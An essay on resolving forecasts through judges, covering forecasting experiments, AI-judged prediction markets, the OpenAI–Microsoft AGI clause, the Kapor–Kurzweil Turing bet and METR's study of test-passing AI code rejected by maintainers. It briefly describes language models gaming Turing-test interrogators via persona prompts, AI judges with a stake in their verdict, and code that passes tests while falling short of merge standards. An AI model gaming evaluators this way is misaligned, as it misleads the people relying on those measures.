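Some of the council's founders tested that arrangement on economic history. Elizabeth Van Nostrand was an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tests a few of a book's claims to see how far to trust the rest. For the experiment she took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added one about the book's overall reliability. One of the ten was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

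The researcher spent three minutes on each claim recording her prior, or first opinion. Her answers were probability distributions, on a scale from 0% to 100%, over how credible she expected to find the claim after ten more hours of research. She also rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10. Forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of work on the claim, and explained their reasoning in comments. They earned more the further they beat the group's combined forecast.

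Van Nostrand had six hours for judging, and a random draw picked eight of the ten claims. The forecasters did not know which eight, so they had a reason to work on all of them. Suppose a draw picks m claims out of n, and write E for the payment a forecaster expects on a claim if Van Nostrand judges it. Before the draw, the expected payment is

(m/n)·E.

The fraction m/n doesn't depend on her forecasts, so if honesty maximises E, it also maximises the whole expression. This argument fails if the organisers look at the forecasts before choosing which claims to send the judge, for instance if they send only the controversial ones.

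In principle, the same eight judgments could support forecasts on a hundred claims, but the organisers noted that the rewards would have to grow in proportion. The chance that any one forecast counts would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, so each prize would have to be ten times as large to justify the same effort.

The organisers gave Van Nostrand an edited version of the forecasters' comments before she began. One forecaster had written that the claim about the legal climate was more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarchy and strengthened merchants. The organisers kept the history in this comment and deleted the opinion. After reaching her own conclusions, Van Nostrand saw the full comments and forecasts and could revise her eight answers, but she changed none of them.

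The last step tested her self-consistency. She drew two of the eight claims at random and researched each for three more hours. For the other six she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new distributions. The organisers found her highly consistent.

Rereading old notes tests whether she turns the same evidence into the same numbers, though she may have remembered her earlier answers. It doesn't test whether a fresh investigation would have found the same evidence. The three extra hours come closer to testing that, but they cover only two claims.

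### How well the forecasters did

The 19 main forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. Many were recruited through effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, or through other forecasting platforms. The group's combined forecast had an average log score of about −0.5. A second group, hired through an online platform for small paid tasks, scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's own three-minute priors.

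*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the detailed report on the experiment, compares a score of −0.5 to giving 70% to something that happens, and a score of −4 to giving it about 5%. These figures fit base-2 logarithms. On the natural-log scale used for the image bet, the same scores would be about −0.35 and −2.8. The comparison with a yes-or-no event is loose because Van Nostrand's answers were whole distributions.

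Her first impressions thus predicted her later conclusions no better than the guesses of hired strangers did, while the recruited forecasters predicted those conclusions well. The forecasters had weeks and the use of a library, while she had three minutes, so their better predictions don't show that they knew her mind better than she did.

The gap between the two groups of forecasters is also hard to interpret. The organisers added the hired group after the main experiment had finished, and its members put in less effort. They also didn't know that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them, so they had less information for predicting her verdicts. The recruits could have done better because they assessed the history better or because they knew more about the judge, and the design doesn't separate these explanations. With only eight questions, the uncertainty was large, and the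 two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the experiment.

The organisers estimated that a combined forecast from the 19 cost about 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, a disappointing result. They based this on a survey of how participants valued their time, and left out their own time. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the companion post on the method's uses and problems, puts the ratio of benefit to cost at about 73%, where the benefit is the reduction in uncertainty relative to Van Nostrand's own research. Together these figures imply that the forecasters supplied 0.73 × 1.2, or about 88%, of the information she did.

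If forecasting a claim takes more work than judging it, having the trusted researcher judge only a random sample does not reduce the total work. Suppose she needs one unit of work to judge a claim and forecasters need 1.2 units to forecast her verdict. Judging a hundred claims herself would take 100 units. Having forecasters cover all hundred while she judges eight would take 120 + 8 = 128. Her own workload would still fall by 92%, which matters if her time is scarce and forecasters are plentiful.

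A smaller crowd might do better. Most of the recruits' contribution came from the first two predictions on each question. An early forecaster may have happened to be among the best, or Van Nostrand's priors may have been too narrow and averaging two or three distributions was enough to widen them. Later forecasters may also have anchored on the combined forecast, which they could see. If two or three people can provide most of the benefit, paying 19 is wasteful, but the organisers did not test a smaller group.

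The hired group's forecasts had a slightly better log score than Van Nostrand's priors, but their estimates of her average answer were worse, so the organisers' calculation gave the group a negative value. The organisers suspected that averaging the forecasts had mainly added uncertainty. The log score penalises misplaced confidence so heavily that a vaguer forecast can score better even when its central estimate is less accurate.

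### What the experiment leaves open

The organisers called their work an exploration and made some decisions as they went along. After seeing the results, they doubled the forecasters' payments because the original scheme had proved too harsh. They published all the data and described the outcome as evidence that the method can work at all, but said that no single result was very robust.

The organisers' value calculation treats Van Nostrand as an unbiased evaluator and her average answer as the truth. The experiment therefore shows that people could predict her answers, but not whether she was right about the Industrial Revolution. The organisers acknowledged that trust in her comes from long familiarity with her work, which is hard to pass on to outsiders. They suggested asking forecasters for two numbers, their prediction of her verdict and their own belief. Someone who predicts her accurately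 and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. They also considered using several evaluators, or scoring an evaluator on how well she predicts her own verdict after more research.

Forecasts can be accurate on average and still miss the cases that matter. The organisers imagine a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict whether she will fund each start-up. A crowd that always answers "no" is right 99 times in 100, but the one it misses may be the investment that pays for the whole fund. A funder of alignment research would have the same problem if nearly all proposals fail and one matters enormously.

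They also worried that the questions easiest to quantify might be the least important, and that turning a mental model into a distribution loses information. For later experiments, they wanted to give Van Nostrand a "distribution buddy" to interview her and work out which curve matched her beliefs.

The most serious flaw is that the comments were not neutral, even with opinions removed, because the forecasters had chosen which facts to include. If most of them expected Britain's laws to look favourable and listed the Glorious Revolution, Van Nostrand started her research with that evidence. She said informally that the comments saved her anything from nothing to an hour per question, so they evidently replaced some of her own research. The organisers acknowledged that the forecasts could be self-fulfilling and proposed repeating the experiment on questions with known answers, without showing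 the judge any comments.

### Predicting and persuading Rohin Shah

In July 2020 another group, the research organisation Ought, ran a competition to predict how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would revise a forecast of when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Participants could try to influence Shah's judgement as part of the competition.

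Shah defined it through an imaginary survey. Each year he would talk to the thousand best-paid AI researchers in industry and the thousand most cited in academia, and decide whether each one

- does work related to AGI;
- broadly understands the safety community's main concerns;
- agrees that at least one of those concerns needs solving before anyone builds superintelligent AGI.

The outcome was the first year in which at least half of those who met the first condition also met the other two. Nobody was going to hold 2,000 conversations a year, so contestants had to predict Shah's forecast of the verdicts he would give if they took place. He expected the concerns on the list to change as the safety community's views did. In 2020, for example, he would have looked for an understanding of how AI systems game their rewards. He would have left out inner alignment, the worry that training may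 produce a system with goals other than the ones it was trained on, because the community had not yet agreed on its importance.

Shah spent about 30 minutes on his prior. He expected some alarming AI failure to come shortly before human-level reasoning, which he placed about 20 years away, and opinion to shift within a decade of it. He put the probability that a majority already agreed at 0.1%, and the probability that this would happen after 2100 or never at 35%. He then planned to read the comments and spend two to five hours on his posterior. In it, those probabilities rose to 3% and 40%.

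Ought offered two prizes of $200. One was for the forecast closest to Shah's posterior, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Write P for the probability Shah gave to each period and Q for the probability a contestant gave it. Taken from Shah's side, the divergence is

Σ P·ln(P/Q) = Σ P·ln P − Σ P·ln Q.

The first sum is the same for every contestant, and the second is the contestant's expected log score if Shah's posterior were correct. So ranking contestants by divergence is equivalent to ranking them by log score, with Shah's beliefs in place of an outcome.

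The other prize rewarded comments that changed Shah's mind. Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5 for its effect on him, and Ought drew a winner at random, with each comment's chance proportional to its rating. The winner, Jacob Pfau, had gone through the 20 most cited AI researchers and estimated that Shah's condition was close to being met already. He later noticed that he had misread the fraction, and lowered his estimate. Pfau also argued that people keep asking famous researchers about AI safety, which prompts those researchers to read about it. Shah said this point moved him slightly towards an earlier date.

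Ethan Perez won the prize for accuracy. He assumed that Shah would not change his forecast much, and looked at which arguments had attracted the most comments and upvotes. He then quadrupled Shah's probability for 2020–2022, raised it by 20% for the following decade and by 15% up to 2040, cut it by 10% for all later years, and rescaled the probabilities to total 100%.

Perez himself thought the evidence pointed to a later date. In his comment, he tried to persuade Shah to move his forecast about five years later, because researchers outside reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, seemed less receptive to safety concerns. But he predicted that Shah would move it earlier, because the other comments leaned that way.

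Perez was also wrong about one end of the distribution. He lowered the probability of "after 2100 or never", whereas Shah raised it. Perez won partly because the other contestants had lowered it more. Shah said one comment had moved him towards a later date. Its writer saw a 60% chance that the condition would not be met by 2100, mostly because of the risk of a global catastrophe, though Shah thought the catastrophe estimate was much too high.

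Some of the change at the other end came from a correction. When a contestant questioned his 0.1%, Shah first thought he had meant to put 1%, then found the lower figure in his notes and agreed that it was "way too confident". Contestants who predicted that change had noticed a weakness in his prior, which took skill but is little evidence of when AI researchers will come to agree with him.

### Keeping persuasion out of the forecast

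The competition served Shah's purpose of learning what he would think after hearing more arguments, but it is an ambiguous test of forecasting, because a contestant could come close to his posterior either by predicting it or by writing the comment that persuaded him. Anyone who tried for both prizes had a reason to make their forecast and arguments agree. In the error model, persuasion changes q, the chance of a given verdict, and a merely appealing argument can change q as much as a good one.

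The contest created other bad incentives too. One contestant admitted to maximising the chance of first place rather than expected accuracy, which a winner-takes-all prize encourages. The same person complained that contestants were confusing their own beliefs with Shah's and predicting implausibly large changes. Another pointed out that contestants had an advantage if they submitted as late as possible, after reading everyone else's comments.

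Separating the roles would remove most of these problems. Commenters could post their evidence before a deadline, and a different group could then submit sealed forecasts of the judge's conclusion. No forecaster could influence the verdict, and none would gain by waiting. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests showing each comment to a random half of the forecasters and paying the commenter according to how much better that half predicts. This improvement is harder to fake than a judge's feeling of having learned something, but it still measures only how well forecasters predict the judge.

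One could measure how the comments affect the judge by letting Van Nostrand read comments on a random half of the claims and research the rest without them. If the forecasts scored equally well on both halves, the self-fulfilling prophecy would be a minor worry. Eight claims are too few for this test, though several dozen might be enough. Withholding every comment would rule out this influence, but it would defeat the purpose for someone like Shah, who wanted the arguments.

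Ought also planned to save the judge's time. In real use, Shah would study the arguments in depth for one question in ten. For the other nine, he would skim them and adopt the predicted posterior as his own view. Random selection would keep the forecasters honest only if they could not tell which questions he would study in depth. Adopting the predictions would also let earlier forecasters partly shape the views that later forecasters had to predict.

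A similar question from that summer failed in a more ordinary way: it resolved as Ambiguous, so nobody received a score. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked what someone identified only as Buck would predict, once better informed, about the computing power used in the largest training run before 2030. It drew 23 forecasters, with a median of 12.3 on the question's scale.

### A market that will ask the AIs

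Manifold is now running a judged question about alignment, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities*. Peter McCluskey announced it in *AI markets on Manifold* (2025), along with two markets on corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. The first is on whether the company that builds the first AGI will put corrigibility first. The second is on whether doing so will produce safe results, and its standard of success comes from the consensus question.

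McCluskey's market resolves one year after Metaculus declares that the criteria in its question on the arrival of AGI have been met. If that hasn't happened by 2050, traders get no result. At resolution, McCluskey will ask three leading AI models whether at least 90% of leading developers agree on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. A plan counts as safe if at least two thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and there is little reason to expect that delaying for more safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe. To count as clear, it must be as specific as the Manhattan Project was a year before Hiroshima, or the Apollo programme two years before the moon landing.

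To address judge drift, McCluskey instructs the models to interpret the prompt as people would have understood it in March 2025. A model in 2035 will still have to reconstruct what readers in 2025 meant by "safe" and "leading". McCluskey has also promised not to trade in the market, which removes the conflict of interest that Alexander had when he scored his own bet.

The AI models are advisers more than judges. McCluskey chooses them based on his impression of their fairness and access to news, and will check their answers against discussions among human experts. Forecasters have to predict Metaculus' ruling on AGI, McCluskey's choice of models, the models' answers and his willingness to overrule them. Besides the general question of how reliable language models are as judges, these models have a stake in the answer. The prompt is about the beliefs of the humans and AIs responsible for creating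 the most capable systems, so a model may be reporting on a consensus about whether to build its successors that includes its own view.

McCluskey will also look at other prediction markets, and expects falling estimates of the risk of catastrophe to confirm a yes. This is a sensible check on three chatbots that are prone to agree. But it also makes other forecasts part of the evidence for resolving this one, so traders who all expect a consensus could help produce the signs of one.

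The draft he posted for comments, *Request for comments on AI related prediction market ideas*, shows how he came to rely on Metaculus for the starting date. He would have liked to define AGI's arrival as the time when AIs do most of the work of keeping AI from killing everyone, but he thought this would be too hard to resolve objectively. He wrote that a company replacing its chief executive with an AI would be a great sign, but that the law would keep a human nominally in charge for years.

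Traders at one point gave the market a 35% chance of resolving yes. They were estimating the chance that experts would agree on a plan, and experts can agree on a plan that fails. A false yes is the dangerous error, and no calibration set exists for estimating how often it would happen. The price is probably also too high. A trader who expects AGI to kill everyone within a year of its arrival has no reason to bet on no, because nobody would be left to pay. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of* describes the opposite case, in which a correct bet on unimaginable wealth pays out when winnings matter least.

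## The expert panel that was to confirm AGI for OpenAI and Microsoft

McCluskey's traders bet play money on whether somebody will rule that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, but OpenAI and Microsoft had real money at stake in such a ruling. For nearly seven years, their partnership contained a clause under which the arrival of AGI would end some of Microsoft's rights. The companies changed the judge and the standard several times, and in April 2026 they replaced both with dates.

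### OpenAI as its own judge

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that announcement. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse.

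OpenAI alone would decide when AGI had been reached, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*. By 2023 that decision fell to the board of its nonprofit parent. In Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, said it would usually be odd to give a board this job. She saw the board's duty to the nonprofit's mission, and the plan for most members to hold no equity, as a safeguard.

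That safeguard covers the members' personal finances but not the interests of the organisation they run. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had one to slow the process down. The charter's wording would not have restrained either side much, because somebody has to decide how much work counts as "most" and whether a system outperforms a lawyer if a lawyer must still check what it writes. The companies kept the contract secret, so outsiders could not see what test the board would apply or whether Microsoft could appeal.

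### A hundred billion dollars

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the two companies added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI", which meant a system capable of generating the maximum profits OpenAI's early investors were entitled to. OpenAI had capped those profits, and press reports put the total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* gives Microsoft's share as $92 billion at the time.

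A profit figure seems to be the sort of fact that forecasting platforms recommend, since an auditor can check it without a theory of intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for the charter's idea of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising with a system that falls well short of that idea, and a machine that did outperform people at most work might earn very little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

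Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argues that the companies could have tied the partnership to profits and left AGI out of it. The threshold makes sense as a financial term, since Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. But the threshold also rose as investors put in more money, so this factual test could drift as a judge's standard can. A system that qualified one year might not have qualified the next, even if neither the system nor anyone's idea of intelligence had changed.

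The profit measure also relied more on judgment than it appeared to. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's board had to determine that the AI could generate the profits, not that it had already done so, and that Microsoft had to approve the method. The question was therefore counterfactual, like the one about the Othello player nobody had built. The board would have had to estimate future prices, costs and competition, and a company's own directors might be optimistic about all three. Microsoft, which gained from delay, could check that optimism by refusing to approve the method.

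How much Microsoft stood to lose is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, which would have left it very vulnerable if it lost access to OpenAI's technology. But a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not anyone called it AGI. If so, an early declaration would have harmed Microsoft much less than one would expect from the clause.

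### A panel without names

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a more conventional company, and could lose up to $10 billion if it missed a deadline at the end of the year. Microsoft obtained several concessions. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would no longer depend on the panel's verdict, and six months later they extended this to the rest of its rights.

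| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, 20% of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply.

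Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI by then, which reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. Suppose OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year. A one-year delay in the panel's confirmation of AGI would then bring Microsoft another $10 billion. As part-owner, Microsoft would bear about $2.7 billion of that cost, leaving it about $7.3 billion better off, ignoring taxes and the timing of payments. OpenAI's other owners would lose the same amount.

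Experts can be independent of both companies and still disagree completely about AGI, so whoever chooses the panel could largely determine its verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticizes the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names. Their announcement did not explain how they would select the panel, what would happen if it deadlocked, or whether the losing side could appeal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, appeared on a podcast together around that time, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* found that they shared no definition of AGI or timeline for it.

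The panel would still have been an improvement on OpenAI judging alone. In the error model, a confirmed yes now needed two yeses. Suppose OpenAI would declare AGI in 95% of cases where it had arrived and 60% of cases where it had not. Add the cautious panel from earlier, with a true-yes rate of 0.8 and a false-yes rate of 0.05. If the panel's errors are independent of OpenAI's, the combined rates are

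s = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and f = 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

Adding the second judge cuts the false-yes rate from 60% to 3% but raises the share of true cases missed from 5% to about 25%. It is doubtful, though, that the two judges are independent. A panel assessing an unreleased model might see mainly the evidence OpenAI chose to show it, and then both judges would tend to make the same mistakes.

The panel could only verify a declaration of AGI made by OpenAI, so without one it had nothing to rule on, however capable the models had become. Anyone forecasting the panel's verdict therefore also had to forecast OpenAI's commercial strategy.

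On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". This may have reassured investors, but outsiders could not check the claim because the definition was unpublished.

### Dates instead of a verdict

Two months later, the companies agreed to new terms. Under these terms, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take this to mean that the AGI condition is gone. Willison's history of the clause records no declaration of AGI by OpenAI and no ruling by the panel.

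The change had more to do with cloud computing than with what counts as intelligence. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the related cloud deal. Microsoft's exclusive rights, which lasted until AGI, were an obstacle to that deal. Under the new terms, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

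It is about as easy as possible to settle whether a date has passed. Neither company can gain by disputing when 2030 arrives, and both can plan around it. The cap on payments, whose size the companies did not disclose, is nearly as easy to apply, since it needs only a running total.

The contract no longer depends on whether anyone has built AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, and the licence expires then even if nobody has built it. The 2019 clause was supposed to keep the most powerful systems out of an ordinary commercial deal, in line with OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and a fixed date can't do that. I think the companies made a reasonable trade as businesses. The old clause was giving the public little protection, because nobody could define its trigger and nobody had named the people who would judge it.

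Judges with a stake in their own verdict are fairly common. Alexander scored his own bet in 2022, and on some cryptocurrency platforms token holders vote to resolve markets in which they may have money. The usual remedies are to find a judge without a stake or to let the two sides' interests cancel out. A much older bet about machine intelligence uses some of each.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with hidden candidates and tries to tell which are human. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

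Kurzweil published the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs it. Each bettor takes one seat or names someone to fill it, and the third goes to someone with a "middle ground" position. If the bettors can't agree on that person, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints one. The committee then picks three judges and three people, called foils, to compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

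In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to pass two tests:

- at least two of the three judges must declare it human;
- when the judges rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

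The ranking makes the test harder. Suppose the committee tells the judges that exactly one candidate is a machine, and the machine is so good that they can only guess. Each judge is then wrong three times in four, and the chance that at least two are wrong is 84%. Two judges could also be wrong about a somewhat worse machine, because a suspicious judge might still pick the wrong candidate. The ranking prevents some of these machines from passing. If two judges rank the computer last, it fails, because its median rank is 1 and every foil's median rank must be higher.

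These rules limit the judges far more than anything OpenAI and Microsoft published limits their expert panel. Each judge has to identify which candidate is a machine, but doesn't have to define intelligence. The organisers know the correct answer and the test measures the judges' mistakes, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set.

Judges can still distort the result. The rules don't penalize them for calling a human a machine, so any computer would fail if two judges called everyone a machine. The committee is supposed to prevent cheating, but it also chooses the judges using its "best judgment", and its middle member could decide whether to use experts or ordinary chat users.

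A larger gap is that the published rules do not explain how to combine the results of a session's trials, of which there are at least three. A computer with a 40% chance of passing each trial, independently of the others, would have a 78% chance of passing at least one of three, a 35% chance of passing a majority, and a 6% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, which gives his side further attempts.

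The definition of a human is also outdated. A foil's intelligence must not have been enhanced by machines, "whether used externally" or through implants, and the examples include an external computer. Read literally, this might exclude nearly everyone who could take part. The bettors can agree to change a rule that proves infeasible, unfair, inconsistent, or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either bettor is unavailable. This provision is the sort of principle Manheim describes, for use when the rules fail.

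### Whether current models would pass

Claims that a machine has passed the Turing test began well before the current models. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was credited with passing it in 2014, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) made the stronger claim. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was human. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time when both models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person fluent in internet slang. Without the persona, the rate for GPT-4.5 was 36%.

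Many people objected that five minutes is too short. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that brief chats don't expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. Turing's paper does mention five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the figure comes from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing. A follow-up with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that GPT-5 won 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 again won 56%. Tripling the time evidently gave the judges little help against LLaMa, although fifteen minutes shared between two candidates is still far less than two hours with each.

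The choice of judges may matter more than the time limit. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test, only various tests like it. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary person making small talk may accept a model as human when an AI expert would expose it. Jones and Bergen recruited students and online participants, most of whom made small talk. Dolan lists expert judges as a topic for future research. If Kapor's side gets experts onto the bet's panel, the 73% figure is a weak guide to what those judges would decide.

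The 73% is strange because a perfect imitation should leave the interrogator guessing. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* therefore holds that a machine should never score above 50%. Interrogators took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, and a model told to play a slangy young introvert could supply both. This games the judge, but it is hard to call it cheating in a test of imitation. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and that these traits aren't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. The bet's rules allow invented histories and don't penalise a computer for seeming more human than the foils, so they would probably allow the same trick.

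Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. On Metaculus, a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% with 525 forecasters. The Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. It resolves yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders have to predict both how capable models will be in 2029 and how a committee will test them. The committee has not yet decided who will question the models or how many trials a machine must pass.

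## Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Programming is one of the few fields where researchers have graded the same AI work both by a factual test and by a judge's verdict. The factual test is whether the code passes the program's automated tests, and the judges are the program's maintainers, who read the code and decide whether to accept it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two in March 2026 and found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed the tests.

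### One benchmark, marked twice

People propose changes to an open-source project's code through pull requests. A maintainer reviews each request and either merges the change into the project or sends it back. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark of AI coding, consists of 500 problems that people had already fixed through pull requests to twelve Python projects.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the benchmark tests a model. The model receives a report of a problem and the project as it stood before a human fixed it, then writes its own fix. A computer then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with others that passed both before and after. The model has to pass all the tests and never sees them. An experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

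METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge.

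METR did not tell the maintainers where any particular change came from. This matters because a change's supposed source can sway some reviewers. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 125 students and professionals choose one security fix from each pair they were shown. Language models had written all the fixes, but the experimenters then falsely told the participants that a person had written one in each pair. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and some admitted to the prejudice.

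In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 respondents were less willing to accept a code cleanup written by AI than one written by a human, and 21 were more willing, although both cleanups had passed the automated checks. This difference is an upper limit on prejudice against AI-written code, because the question about AI always came second and also mentioned an extra explanation from a human.

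METR's blinding was imperfect. A maintainer might remember an old fix from the project or recognise a model's style, and either would make the models look worse than they are.

### The size of the gap

On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers.

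The tests have a false-yes rate too. If 33% of the changes deserve merging and all of those pass the tests, more than a third of the rest also pass.

The maintainers' mildest complaint was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They also found more serious faults, where a change broke another part of the project or did not solve the reported problem. More thorough tests could catch many of these serious faults because the faults affect what the program does, but it is much harder to test whether the next programmer will understand the code.

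The mix of complaints also changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional passing changes were poorly written. The test score therefore reflected an improvement that the merge decisions did not, since badly written code that works is surely better than code that doesn't work.

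The 2026 study was lenient in one respect. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the models to write any. In *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison on 18 tasks, METR's own staff had marked changes down for missing documentation and inadequate tests.

METR is much less sure whether the gap is growing, and five models are too few to establish a trend. The maintainers' figure rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' figure rose faster than the test score.

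METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because nearly all the tasks are short.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks such gaps close fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, the 8-minute figure based on maintainers' decisions would reach 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months. This assumes that code quality, as maintainers judge it, improves as fast as AI capabilities in general, which METR's trend data are too weak to confirm.

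### Changes the projects had already merged

The 47 human changes were the reference solutions, and all of them had been merged into their projects. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. Without this comparison, METR would have attributed the whole 35-point gap to the models, when nearly a third of it came from the judges' strictness.

The missing 32% has several possible explanations. The person reviewing a change in the study may not have been the one who merged it, so the figure mixes disagreement between judges with a single judge's inconsistency. Half the benchmark's problems date from 2020 or earlier, and a project's standards can rise in that time. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally accompany a review. Some of the original decisions may also have been mistakes.

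Most of the objections were probably small. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being fit to merge, and they rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap between models and tests fell from 35 points to 24.

METR's correction takes 68% as the most that a faultless contributor could expect, and divides by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is

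0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 0.50.

In the error model, 0.68 is the maintainers' true-yes rate, s, and the full correction is p = (q − f)/(s − f). METR's division is what remains when the false-yes rate, f, is zero, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have turned down. Judges who refuse a third of good work probably let some bad work through as well. With f at 0.10, the same 34% implies

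(0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41.

This calculation assumes that the maintainers saw every change. In METR's main analysis, they saw only changes that had passed the tests, so there were fewer bad changes for them to accept by mistake. For a model that passed on 60% of tasks, the result would be 48%.

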